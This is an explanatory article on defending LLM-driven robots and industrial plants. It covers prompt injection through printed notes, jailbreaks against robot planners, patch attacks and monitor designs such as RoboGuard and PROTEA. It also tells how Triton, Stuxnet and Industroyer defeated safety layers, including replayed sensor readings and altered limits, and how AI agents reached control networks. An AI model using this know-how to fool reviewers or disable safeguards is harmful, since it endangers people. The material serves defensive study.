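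Masking is a fixed transformation that covers all the writing it finds, whatever the words mean, so an attacker gains nothing by making a note more persuasive. Its weak point is finding the writing, because text detectors are commonly trained models too and might miss unusual lettering. Masking also doesn't protect against an adversarial patch that contains no words.

All three defenses left the sorting task intact, but that task required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues name medication labels among the cases where masking could do harm. On the hospital robot, masking would hide the patient's name on the box and the room number on the door. It would also hide the word "bleach" on a bottle, which a model may need to recognise the danger. The robot could instead identify a box by a barcode, which an ordinary program would compare with the pharmacy's order.

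### Reviewing a plan step by step

PROTEA uses a language model to judge plans. It first reduces the description of the surroundings to the objects involved in the plan. The judge then receives one action at a time, along with the current state of those objects and the actions already taken. If the judge classifies the action as harmless, a second call to a language model updates the state, for example by recording that the cup now contains bleach. If the judge classifies it as malicious, the robot stops.

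For the tests, Altaweel and colleagues inserted 91 harmful behaviours into 750 household plans. In the hardest cases, five or more harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They measured *recall*, the share of malicious plans that the judge caught, and *precision*, the share of its alarms that were correct. The table compares PROTEA with a judge that reads the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
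|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these models, checking plans step by step caught no more attacks than checking them whole, and it raised more false alarms. For example, the judges flagged a robot for approaching a bin before it had thrown anything away, or for switching on a second light. Step-by-step checking did help weaker models. Phi-4 caught only 50.7% of malicious plans when given each plan whole, and PROTEA raised its recall substantially.

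False alarms would be a bigger problem in a hospital than in this dataset. Nearly all of a delivery robot's plans are harmless, so a larger share of the alarms would be wrong, and staff would have a reason to switch the judge off. The judges were worst at noticing the loss of important items such as keys. In a demonstration of one malicious plan, a real robot threw a medicine container in the bin.

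### Keeping the reviewer away from the request

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which divides the review between a language model and a logical procedure. The language model works from a description of the robot's functions, general safety rules and the robot's current map of places and objects. It never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak cannot reach it directly.

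Suppose the hospital robot has a rule to avoid hazardous areas, and its map shows a chemical spill in corridor 3. The model reasons through each rule and writes a specific constraint in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Here the constraint would be G ¬goto(corridor_3), meaning "at every moment, do not go to corridor 3". RoboGuard joins the constraints from all n rules into one formula:

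φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

An ordinary program turns this formula into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it, one action at a time. If the plan ends in a permitted state, it goes ahead unchanged. The design is meant to keep as much of the user's plan as the rules allow, but the published algorithm discards a plan that fails and uses only the safety specification, φ_safe. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe. Their proof does not cover whether the language model wrote the right formula, which in some tests required the model to work out that a hammer could serve as a weapon.

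Tests of RoboGuard used a planner based on GPT-4o and 70 harmful prompts in three kinds of simulated environment. RoboPAIR prompts, prepared in advance, produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. All the safe tasks still succeeded with RoboGuard. On a real Clearpath Jackal robot, RoboGuard reduced the rate of unsafe behaviour from 100% to 0% across 35 harmful requests.

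A defense may do well only because nobody designed the attack with it in mind. An *adaptive* attacker knows about the defense and adjusts to it. RoboPAIR attacks on the guarded robot succeeded 2.5% of the time when the attacker could see only RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% when it could also see the map and the generated rules. This is good evidence that shielding the model works against hostile requests. However, each attacker had only 15 queries, and someone with longer access could keep trying. If each attack independently had a 5.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the thirteenth attack.

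The protection also depends on the underlying model. When the rule-writing model did not reason step by step, the attack success rate in one environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) repeated the 70-prompt benchmark with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in place of GPT-4o. RoboGuard let through seven attacks (10%), and a simpler judge that reviews a single plan let through two (2.86%). These counts are small and the paper proposes a rival method, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is better. But it does show that RoboGuard's published 2.3% does not necessarily hold with another model.

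### Retraining a policy against patches

Reviewing a written plan does not help when a VLA outputs motion directly. *Adversarial fine-tuning* instead trains the policy further on attacked images so that it learns to act correctly despite the attacks.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, started from a diagnosis of how patches work. When a VLA computes an action, it gives each region of the image a weight, called attention. Their patch drew this weight away from the gripper and the target object. To counter it, they trained a copy of OpenVLA on disturbed images and penalised it for departing from the original model's behaviour on clean ones. The penalty was

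L = 0.5 L_feat + 1.0 L_pcad + 0.3 L_geo

L_feat compares the visual features, L_pcad compares the attention behind the actions, and L_geo compares how features relate to one another in regions relevant to the instruction. The training changes only the model's image encoder, so the robot runs no slower.

In simulation, the patch made the original policy fail every task. A policy retrained with an earlier form of adversarial fine-tuning failed 96.6% of tasks with the patch, and one retrained with the new form failed 28.6%. The second retrained policy failed 23.5% even without a patch, so the patch added only about five percentage points. The patch had the largest effect on long tasks, where it raised that policy's failure rate from 46.6% to 56.8%. On a real arm, the patch cut the original policy's success rate from 72% to 23%, while the policy retrained with the new form reached 65%.

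The simulated test was adaptive, meaning the researchers optimised the patch again for the retrained policy. On the real arm, they used the same printed patch against every policy. The adaptive attack also kept its original objective, which relies partly on capturing attention, an effect that the retraining counters. The choice of attack matters, because with the earlier defense, policies failed 65.8% of tasks under the attack published alongside it and 96.6% under the new one. Independent researchers have not yet tested the new defense with their own attacks.

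### Can one attack fool both the planner and the reviewer?

A reviewer that receives the same image as the planner may follow the same note. The printed-note study tested this directly with a verification step that used the same model and photograph. The step removed 85% to 100% of successful attacks, so a second check often helps even without new information, perhaps because the verifier has the narrower task of judging whether the plan follows the command. But the remaining failures were concentrated among notes phrased as safety matters on Gemini, and among notes that claimed authority on GPT-4o. The verifier was therefore weakest against a kind of note that had also worked best on the planner.

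Using a different company's model as the reviewer would avoid some shared errors, but not all. The note written as an operator's override worked on all three models, and patches made for one policy can disrupt others.

Giving the reviewer different information offers more protection. RoboGuard's rule-writing model and PROTEA's judge do not receive the user's request, so neither a jailbreak nor a backdoor's trigger word in that request reaches them directly. Both still depend on a description of the surroundings, which on a working robot comes largely from its cameras. If perception records bleach as water, the judge has no basis for flagging the cup. Such errors also happen without an attacker. In the doll trials, Sun and colleagues found that two models mistook the doll for a bag. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would defeat RoboGuard. If the mapping software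 copied words from a sign into an object's name, instructions printed on the sign could reach a model that never receives the user's request.

Attacks that mislead the planner and its reviewer together are the least tested part of the problem. RoboGuard's adaptive attackers changed the wording of requests, not the scene. PROTEA's malicious plans varied in how well they hid the harm, but nobody optimised them against the judge. The printed-note study left optimised notes to future work. None of these experiments tested an attacker who prepares one object to mislead both, or a backdoor in a base model that both share.

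The available success rates are also lower than engineers require for a certified safety function. Jindal and colleagues describe the gaps they found as obstacles to meeting IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1, two standards that define levels of reliability for such functions. Google DeepMind prohibits the use of Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare, in its model card.

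## How do industrial plants keep safety separate from control?

The ordinary control system in a refinery or chemical plant can fail in too many ways for engineers to trust it with people's lives, so for decades they have added a second, much simpler system used only to bring the process to a safe state. The second system helps only if it keeps working when the first one fails. Engineers have long designed it to withstand random faults, and more recently they have also had to protect it against intruders.

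### From the gas valve to the head office

An imaginary refinery heats crude oil before distillation by passing it through steel tubes in a gas-fired furnace. If the tubes get too hot, they can burst and pour oil into the flames.

The Purdue model sorts the equipment around this heater into levels. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. *Operational technology*, or OT, is their term for industrial control systems and similar equipment, such as building controls.

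| Level | What belongs there | At the heater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | A thermometer in the oil line and a valve on the gas line |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small computer that moves the valve to hold the oil at a set temperature |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screen where an operator watches the heater and changes its settings |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | A database, called a historian, that stores readings from every unit |
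| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Orders, production planning and email |

Instructions travel down the levels and measurements travel up. Suppose the head office decides to process more oil. Planners change the schedule at level 4, and an operator raises the oil flow at level 2. The oil temperature starts to fall because the burners now have more oil to heat. Within seconds, and without help from the levels above, the controller at level 1 opens the gas valve a little. It compares the measured temperature with the set one and moves the valve to reduce the difference.

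The levels also show roughly how far an intruder has to go. Someone who steals an office password arrives at level 4 or 5 and must cross several boundaries to reach the valve. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the British cybersecurity agency NCSC and its partners, recommends placing a buffer network between the office and the plant. The plant sends a copy of the historian's data to the buffer, and office computers query the copy, so an accountant can look up the heater's temperature without any connection to the heater.

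### Zones, conduits and security levels

Ranking equipment by level does not account for how much harm its failure could do. The heater's ordinary controller and its safety controller are both at level 1, but a failure of the ordinary controller may only interrupt production, while a failure of the safety controller could kill people. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, groups equipment by its security needs instead. A *zone* is a group of equipment with the same needs, and a *conduit* is a controlled connection between two zones. The refinery can put the safety controller, its sensors and the workstation used to program it in a separate zone.

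Filters control what passes through a conduit. The simplest is an access control list, which permits or blocks traffic by address, port and protocol. NCSC treats some such filtering as the minimum between zones. Deep packet inspection also examines the content of each message, so it can pass a command that reads a temperature and block one that changes a setting. But to inspect encrypted traffic, the filter has to decrypt it, and an intruder who takes over the filter can then read or alter everything that passes. Zones can also be very small. In one of NCSC's examples, a sensor may communicate only with its own controller, not with anything else in the same zone.

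IEC 62443 also defines four security levels, based on the threat a zone should withstand. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial systems, and level 4 covers those who also have extensive resources and strong motivation. The owner sets a target level for each zone and compares it with the level the installed equipment achieves. The refinery might accept level 2 for the historian and require level 3 or 4 for the safety system.

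Many sites lack even basic divisions between systems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports on attacks against hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with systems unrelated to running the plant.

Even good divisions between networks can fail. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) warns that people bridge the gaps, misconfigure virtual networks and write access rules that are too generous. *Zero trust* means that a device gets no access merely for being inside the network, and that defenders plan as if an intruder were already there. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, describes a laboratory test that supports this assumption.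 The consulting firm Booz Allen gave AI agents a foothold at the edge of an unfamiliar industrial network. The agents reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, found ways around obstacles and moved physical equipment. The heater's safety system therefore has to work even when an intruder can already operate the gas valve.

### Why the heater has two controllers

The ordinary controller is part of the *basic process control system*, which keeps the refinery producing. The *safety instrumented system*, or SIS, may do nothing visible for months. It has its own thermometer, controller and shut-off valve on the gas line. When the temperature passes a fixed limit, it closes that valve regardless of the effect on production.

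Suppose both systems used the same thermometer, and it began to read 50 degrees too low. The ordinary controller would open the gas valve to add heat, and the SIS would do nothing because it received the same false reading. A single fault would cause the overheating and keep the SIS from detecting it. Similarly, a shared valve that jammed open would both cause overheating and prevent the shutdown. If the systems shared a controller, a crash or a programming mistake could disable both.

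A separate SIS can also stay simple. Engineers often adjust the ordinary control system to improve production, and if the safety logic ran on the same controller, they would have to recheck that logic after each change.

*TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos on the Triton malware aimed at a safety system in the Middle East, also describes how manufacturers ordinarily build safety controllers. They use error-correcting memory and redundant parts, and they can configure the outputs to move to a known safe state if the main processors fail or, in some designs, if the power fails. On the heater, electric power could hold the shut-off valve open against a spring, so that if the cable were cut, the spring would close the valve and stop the burners.

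The Triconex controllers that Triton targeted have three processors, which run the same logic and vote on each output in every cycle. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service, so a flipped bit in a single processor can't cause a wrong decision. But voting doesn't help if the logic is wrong or an intruder replaces it, because all three processors then produce the same wrong answer.

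### Four ways to connect the two systems

Operators want the safety system's readings on their screens, and a connection that carries readings out may also let commands in. Dragos describes options ranging from a fully shared network to a separate one.

| Connection | Cost to the plant | What an intruder on the control network can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | The cheapest: the two systems share wiring and support | All the SIS's services, including reprogramming |
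| Read-only firewall | The firewall, and a visit to the safety workstation for every change | The readings that the firewall lets out, and more only through a weakness in the firewall |
| One-way link | Special hardware, and no way to send requests to the SIS over the link | The readings, but not the SIS itself |
| Full separation | A second network, and the loss of safety readings for ordinary control | Nothing over the network |

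A network shared by the control system and the safety instrumented system (SIS) is most dangerous when engineers also work remotely. An engineer typically connects from an office computer to an intermediate machine in the buffer network, and from there to the control network. An intruder with the engineer's password can take the same route and, on a shared network, reach the SIS's programming service and perhaps its workstation, where the intruder can study how the system works. According to Dragos, safety controllers generally have the same security profile as ordinary industrial controllers, so most of the protection has to come from the network around them. Control Global's *How to protect industrial environments against cyber threats* advises owners to weigh these risks fully before the two systems share networks and equipment.

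With a read-only firewall, the SIS and its workstation are both on the protected side. The firewall lets readings out but blocks commands to the safety outputs and access to the programming service. Engineers have to walk to the workstation to change the safety logic, but this is a minor inconvenience because safety logic should change much less often than ordinary control logic. The firewall itself is the weak point, because its software may have flaws or the wrong settings.

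A one-way link removes that weakness with a *data diode*, hardware that can carry data in only one direction, so no mistake in the settings can reopen the return path. NCSC cautions that a diode does not make the data's content trustworthy. It also advises against pairing two diodes in opposite directions with software that manages the exchange, since that lets untrusted data back in. At the heater, an intruder on the control network could still falsify the copied readings on the operator's screen, but the SIS would continue to act on the real ones.

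Malware can still reach a fully separated safety system through physical routes, such as an infected maintenance laptop or a USB stick. CISA's zero-trust guidance calls removable media a significant route into isolated systems.

An intruder on the control network can open the gas valve under any of these arrangements. If the SIS shares that network, the intruder may be able to disable it first. Under the other arrangements, the SIS should detect the heat and close its own valve, so the refinery would lose production but the heater would survive.

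An attacker may want to cause that loss. Dragos considered a shutdown the most likely result of an attack on an SIS, because causing one takes much less knowledge than causing physical damage. A false trip stops the plant directly. An unexplained change in the settings may also lead to a shutdown, because staff would no longer trust the SIS and would have to investigate.

Designers planned for failed connections before they planned for attacks. Process Engineering's *Open to cyber attack* quotes a design rule that a failed communication interface must not prevent the safety instrumented system (SIS) from bringing the process to a safe state. The rule doesn't cover a working connection that delivers a forged command.

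### Multiplying the layers

Engineers use *layer-of-protection analysis* to estimate how much risk remains. It starts with an *initiating event*, such as a fault that leaves the gas valve too far open. Suppose this fault happens once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The refinery has two protective layers. The first is a high-temperature alarm, with its own thermometer, that prompts an operator to close a hand valve. If that fails, the second layer, the SIS, closes the shut-off valve.

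Each layer has a *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it does not work when needed. Suppose it is 0.1 for the alarm and operator together and 0.01 for the SIS. In 10,000 years there would be about 1,000 initiating events. The operator would stop 900 of them, and the SIS would stop 99 of the remaining 100. One would end in a fire. For n layers, the calculation is

f_harm = f_init × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

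Here f_init is the frequency of the initiating event and each P is one layer's probability of failure on demand. For the heater, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 harms a year.

The figure for a device such as the SIS depends on hidden faults. A shut-off valve can rust in place, and nobody finds out until the next test or the next emergency. If such faults occur at a rate of λ a year and technicians test the valve every T years, a fault stays hidden for half the interval on average. The valve is therefore out of action for a share of the time equal to about

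P ≈ λT / 2

If a hidden fault occurs once every 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year, and testing once a year gives P = 0.01. Testing every six months would halve P.

IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, groups these probabilities into *safety integrity levels*. Level 1 covers probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1, level 2 covers 0.001 to 0.01, and each further level is ten times stricter. These levels are unrelated to the security levels in IEC 62443, so a controller that rarely fails from random faults can still accept a new program from anyone on its network.

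### When one fault defeats two layers

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the SIS is no more likely to fail when the alarm has already failed. Without that assumption, the formula is

f_harm = f_init × P(alarm layer fails) × P(SIS fails | alarm layer fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". With separate thermometers and no other shared weakness, the last term is still 0.01.

Now suppose the refinery saves money by connecting the alarm and the SIS to one thermometer. Suppose also that each layer is as reliable as before, so that in 1,000 demands the alarm layer fails 100 times and the SIS fails 10 times. If the thermometer causes 5 of the SIS's 10 failures, the alarm fails in those 5 cases too. The other 5 coincide with an alarm failure about one time in ten, which adds roughly half a case. The SIS therefore fails in about 5.5 of the 100 cases in which the alarm layer has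 failed, and its conditional failure probability is 0.055:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.00055 harms a year

That is one fire in about 1,800 years instead of one in 10,000, although neither layer has become less reliable. If the thermometer caused all 10 of the SIS's failures, the conditional probability would be 0.1 and the result would be 0.001 harms a year, the same as with no alarm at all. A robot has a similar problem when its planner and a reviewing model receive the same camera image.

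Common-cause failures also limit how much redundancy helps inside a device. Suppose each of three voting processors has a 0.01 chance of failing, and the vote is wrong when at least two fail. If failures are independent, the chance of a wrong vote is about 3 × 0.01² = 0.0003. But if one failure in twenty affects all three processors, those shared failures alone add 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Adding another identical processor would not reduce that 0.0005.

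### What counts as an independent layer

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, sets conditions for counting a safeguard as an *independent protection layer*. The safeguard must be able to prevent the harm by itself, whatever caused the hazard and whatever the other safeguards have done. The plant must also be able to test it and check the records. The heater's alarm would not qualify if its signal came from the ordinary controller, because the fault that opened the gas valve might also silence the alarm. It also would not qualify if the tubes could burst in two minutes and the operator needed five to reach the hand valve.

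IEC 61511 requires designers to examine whether protective layers could fail together, considering their independence, diversity and physical separation. It also does not let engineers claim that the ordinary control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, unless they build that system to the same standard as a safety instrumented system (SIS). This limit applies however well the control system has performed, and even to controllers far simpler than a learned policy.

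### When the failure is deliberate

The figure of 0.01 for the SIS is the fraction of time it is unable to work. It applies only if the valve breaks and the heater overheats independently, so that the two rarely coincide. An intruder can make them coincide by disabling the SIS and then opening the gas valve.

An intruder can also pick the moment when the other safeguards are weakest. The alarm layer's failure probability of 0.1 is an average over busy and quiet shifts, and over experienced and new operators. The SIS's 0.01 does not apply while technicians have it bypassed for a test. An intruder watching the control network could wait for a night when only one operator is on duty and the SIS is bypassed.

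If an attacker who can control the gas valve can also reach the alarm and the SIS, the probability that each fails can approach 1. Harm then occurs as often as attacks succeed. One successful attack every 50 years would mean 0.02 harms a year, 200 times the calculated 0.0001. The plant can't measure how often attacks will succeed by testing equipment, because that depends on who wants to attack and what they have learned.

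Certification against random faults does not protect a safety controller from deliberate attack. Process Engineering reports that a company broke into a certified safety controller during a live demonstration at a 2008 security conference and put it into an unsafe state.

Breaking into the SIS is not enough to destroy the heater. Dragos pointed out in 2017 that an attacker would also need to know where removing the SIS's protection would let the process run out of control, and whether another physical safeguard would intervene. Dragos thought an attacker was unlikely to learn all this through the network alone, so it expected only skilled, well-funded groups with plenty of time to manage such an attack.

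Attackers now need less skill and time. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many American incidents in which intruders used AI agents to automate parts of an attack, including against critical infrastructure. The agents exploit the same kinds of weakness as before, but they work faster, against more targets and along more routes. This matters most for safeguards that were safe mainly because few attackers had the patience to find a way in, and it does not affect a mechanical relief valve with no network connection.

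CISA's zero-trust guidance recommends that plants decide in advance when to shut down. If staff find an intruder on the safety network, shutting down can limit the damage to financial loss, but they may reasonably keep the plant running if the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation. The responses differ because an intruder on the safety network may have altered the SIS. The formula's 0.01 for the SIS then no longer applies, and the refinery can count only on the alarm and the operator.

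### Where a language model sits in a plant and in a robot

The nine agencies' December 2025 guidance also describes where plants use AI. Predictive models trained on measurements are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Some modern controllers run small predictive models at level 1, for example to detect abnormal readings. Language models are typically used in the business networks at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant.

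This part of the guidance describes common practice. On safety, CISA and its partners advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can give operators plausible but false information.

The agencies' advice on ordinary control is less strict. They say plants should limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also prefer that the plant push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the control network.

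At the refinery, a language model might analyze exported temperature data and recommend cleaning the heater's tubes next month. An engineer can reject the recommendation if it is wrong. Even if the engineer accepts it, the ordinary controller still regulates the gas and the safety instrumented system (SIS) still enforces the limit.

On the hospital robot, a VLA does the job of the heater's level 1 controller, although it contains the kind of language model that plants usually keep at levels 4 and 5. The heater's controller only compares two temperatures, so engineers can test it across its whole range, which they can't do with a VLA. The VLA also acts without the people and simpler controllers that would stand between a language model and a valve in a plant. A planner that calls fixed skills is closer to the plant's arrangement.

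The agencies wrote for the owners of critical infrastructure, not for robot makers. If their sentence about safety decisions is applied to a robot, a VLA could still move the arm, but the robot could not rely on the VLA to decide when the arm must stop.

The advice on control is harder to apply to robots. A person can't approve 200 joint targets a second, and CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. They suggest safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors as points where a person can step in, but a robot would need automatic versions of these checks. The hospital robot also has no conventional controller that could finish the delivery if the VLA failed, so it would have to stop or hand over to a person. If the VLA ran on a remote server, motion commands would arrive continuously over the network, the reverse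 of the arrangement the agencies prefer.

Newer guidance covers AI that acts by itself in more depth. In April 2026, the American intelligence agency NSA (2026), its Australian counterpart and others released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which covers AI agents in critical infrastructure and the risks they inherit from language models. The zero-trust guidance, released a day earlier, recommends small network zones that separate control systems from safety systems, so that an intruder in one cannot disable the other. In a robot, the boundary between the two still needs a filter or a one-way link, even if they sit a few centimetres apart in the same casing.

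## What happened when safety layers were attacked or switched off?

The refinery heater's safety system depends on having its own sensor, its own valve and an unaltered temperature limit. In six real cases, a protective layer shared something with the equipment it guarded, or somebody had removed the layer or switched it off. Attackers exploited such weaknesses in four of the cases, in Saudi Arabia, Iran, Ukraine and Poland. The other two, involving a radiotherapy machine and a self-driving test car, had no attacker and were the only fatal ones.

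### Triton: a safety controller that accepted new logic

In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system (SIS) of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which E&E News identifies as Petro Rabigh. According to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*, the plant had installed its Schneider Electric Triconex controllers, a 2001 model, in 2007.

An engineer must turn a physical key to the program position before changing the logic on such a controller. With the key in the run position, the controller rejects program changes. A remote intruder can't turn a key, so this switch could have protected the controllers even after every network defense had failed. But staff had left the key in the program position while the plant was operating, and the cabinets were unlocked. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, six controllers were left in the program position, perhaps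 because staff wanted to avoid a ten-minute walk from the control room.

The safety system was also less isolated than it should have been. The intruders got in through the company's office systems and logged on to a Windows XP machine that somebody had accidentally exposed to remote access. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* reports that they infected six engineering systems. They also broke into the ordinary control system, which came from a different manufacturer.

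From there, the attackers needed a computer that could reach the safety controller, detailed knowledge of how it worked, and a key in the wrong position. They did not need a software flaw in the controller because, according to Dragos' *TRISIS Takeaways*, its programming protocol did not authenticate the sender and the controller did not enforce passwords. They disguised their malware as a Triconex program for analyzing logs, and no antivirus product detected it at the time.

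In June 2017, the attackers knocked an emergency shutdown system at the plant offline, according to Dark Reading. The plant restarted, and analysts told E&E News that Schneider Electric had missed a chance to find the intruders then. The plant shut down again on 4 August, according to Schneider Electric. Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August, but Darknet Diaries places the events on a Friday evening, which fits the 4th.

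On that day, the safety controller detected an anomaly in the code the attackers had injected, and it shut the plant down. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) describes the trigger as a failed validation of the code. Investigators then found the malware.

The shutdown was probably the attackers' mistake. Dragos at first considered a shutdown the most likely aim of an attack on an SIS, but changed its view after further analysis of the malware. The malware gave the attackers lasting access, which they could use to manipulate the controller's outputs and replace its logic. Someone who only wanted to stop the plant could have done so with a single change to the logic. Dragos concluded that the attackers probably meant to combine this access with an attack on the ordinary control system.

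Keeping the key in the run position would have prevented the infection, but once the malware was in the controller's memory, the attackers could keep changing the logic even after staff turned the key back to run. Dragos also found that nobody could tell for certain from the outside whether a controller was infected, because the malware could falsify whatever the controller reported. Schneider Electric's advice after the attack includes displaying an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is in the program position, which would have let the control room notice a forgotten key.

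### Does failing safe make up for broken security?

Dragos cautioned in 2017 that breaking an SIS's security does not necessarily break its safety, because the system may still fail safe. On 4 August the attackers controlled the safety controller and the plant still stopped safely, which supports this argument.

However, a controller fails safe only when it detects a fault, such as a loss of power, a crashed processor or corrupted code. Suppose the SIS on the refinery's heater closes the gas valve at 400 °C, and an attacker changes that limit to 700 °C. The controller has no fault to detect, so it leaves the valve open at 600 °C and the tubes burst.

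The damage from that one change would not depend on any further action by the attacker. With the limit out of reach, the SIS fails on every demand, so its probability of failure in the heater calculation rises from 0.01 to 1:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 fires a year

Ordinary faults would then cause a fire about once in 100 years instead of once in 10,000.

Dragos acknowledged this exception and said that changing the limits was the main way the malware could endanger people. It did not receive the files containing the replacement logic, so it could not determine what the attackers intended to change. It had no evidence that the safety function ever failed to act when the plant needed it.

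The argument therefore holds for attacks that break a safety controller, but not for attacks that leave it working with different instructions. On the hospital robot, brakes that engage when the safety controller loses power would protect people if the controller crashed, but not if someone had used a maintenance login to multiply the arm's speed limit by ten.

### Stuxnet: protection that received a recording

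Stuxnet is malware built to attack Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed, broke often, and a small rise in gas pressure put extra stress on their rotors. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the plant's two-part protection system. When a centrifuge started to vibrate, three fast valves cut it off from the others. This could raise the pressure in the remaining centrifuges, so each group of centrifuges, called a stage, also had an exhaust valve that opened when the pressure passed a set limit.

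Iran used the protection system every day, not just in emergencies, to keep production going despite broken centrifuges. One Siemens controller handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to 984 centrifuges and also passed the readings to the operators' screens. Anyone who took over the controller could disable the protection and hide that they had done so.

The early version of Stuxnet reached that controller through the computers engineers used to program it. The malware could arrive on an infected laptop or in a configuration file on a USB stick, so it needed no outside network connection. Once installed, it sat between the controller's genuine program and the controller's electrical inputs and outputs.

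During an attack, the malware replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings in a loop. The protection logic kept running, but it received the recorded readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and software alarms also received the recorded readings. Meanwhile, the malware closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out of them.

That left the exhaust valves, which had their own small pressure controllers. The main controller could change these controllers' calibration, the setting that converts a sensor's signal into a pressure, so they were less independent than they looked. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the malware changed this setting so that every pressure counted as normal. The exhaust valves then stayed closed however high the pressure rose.

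A later version, from 2009, attacked the motors instead. It raised the rotor speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break. Langner found that, contrary to many accounts, this version did not replay recorded readings. It suspended the genuine program, so the last speed stored in the controller's memory stayed there. This version did not interfere with the protection system, which would still have isolated a centrifuge if its rotor broke.

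The amount of damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which exceeded the usual rate of breakage. They consider Stuxnet a possible cause, but Langner warns that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause.

A second display or alarm would not have exposed the false readings if it took its data from the infected controller, but a sensor wired to a different device might have. The only signal Langner mentions that did not pass through the controller was sound. He points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

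### Ukraine: an outage as the first step

A *protective relay* measures the current in a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the current becomes dangerous, for example after a short circuit. In December 2016, attackers cut power in the Kyiv region with malware known as both Industroyer and Crashoverride. Power returned after just over an hour, so the attack seemed less serious than a 2015 attack that caused outages of up to six hours.

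WeLiveSecurity's *Industroyer* (2017) described a component of the malware that used a known flaw in Siemens SIPROTEC relays to make them unresponsive. The relays accepted network messages from the same intruders who were operating the breakers, so a single intrusion could reach both the power supply and its protection.

SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a later reassessment of the attack by Joe Slowik, a researcher at Dragos. In his reconstruction, the attackers planned to open the breakers to cause an outage, delete files on the control computers to make recovery harder, and then disable the relays. The most harmful part would have come when the operators restored power, because a surge could have damaged transmission equipment that no longer had overcurrent protection. Replacing that equipment might have taken months.

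The attempt failed because the tool's code contained errors. The attackers also compromised fewer control systems than planned. Slowik inferred their aim from the order of the steps, since nobody has a statement of their plan. Even a working tool might not have caused physical damage, and other safeguards in the grid might have limited any damage it did cause. Dragos still considers the attempt on the relays more important than the blackout, because it suggests that the outage was meant to prepare for physical destruction.

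When a relay stops responding, current keeps flowing, but the relay's protection is missing when the next fault occurs. Opening breakers whenever a relay stops responding would prevent this, but it would also let an attacker cause a blackout by disabling relays. The choice is easier for robot designers in most cases, because stopping a robot arm when it loses the safety controller's signal usually does less harm than cutting power to a city.

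### Poland: default passwords and damaged firmware

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats homes for almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that investigated the attack, described it in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026.

Each farm feeds the grid through a substation, which usually has no staff on site. The substation's protection relays detect electrical faults and isolate them. Other controllers let the grid operator monitor and command it remotely. Many of the farms had divided this equipment into separate network segments.

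All the segments at a farm depended on one device, which served as both the firewall and the entry point for remote maintenance. It was reachable from the internet and required only a password to log in. With administrator rights on it, the attackers could enter every segment or change the rules that kept the segments apart. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given access to many farms.

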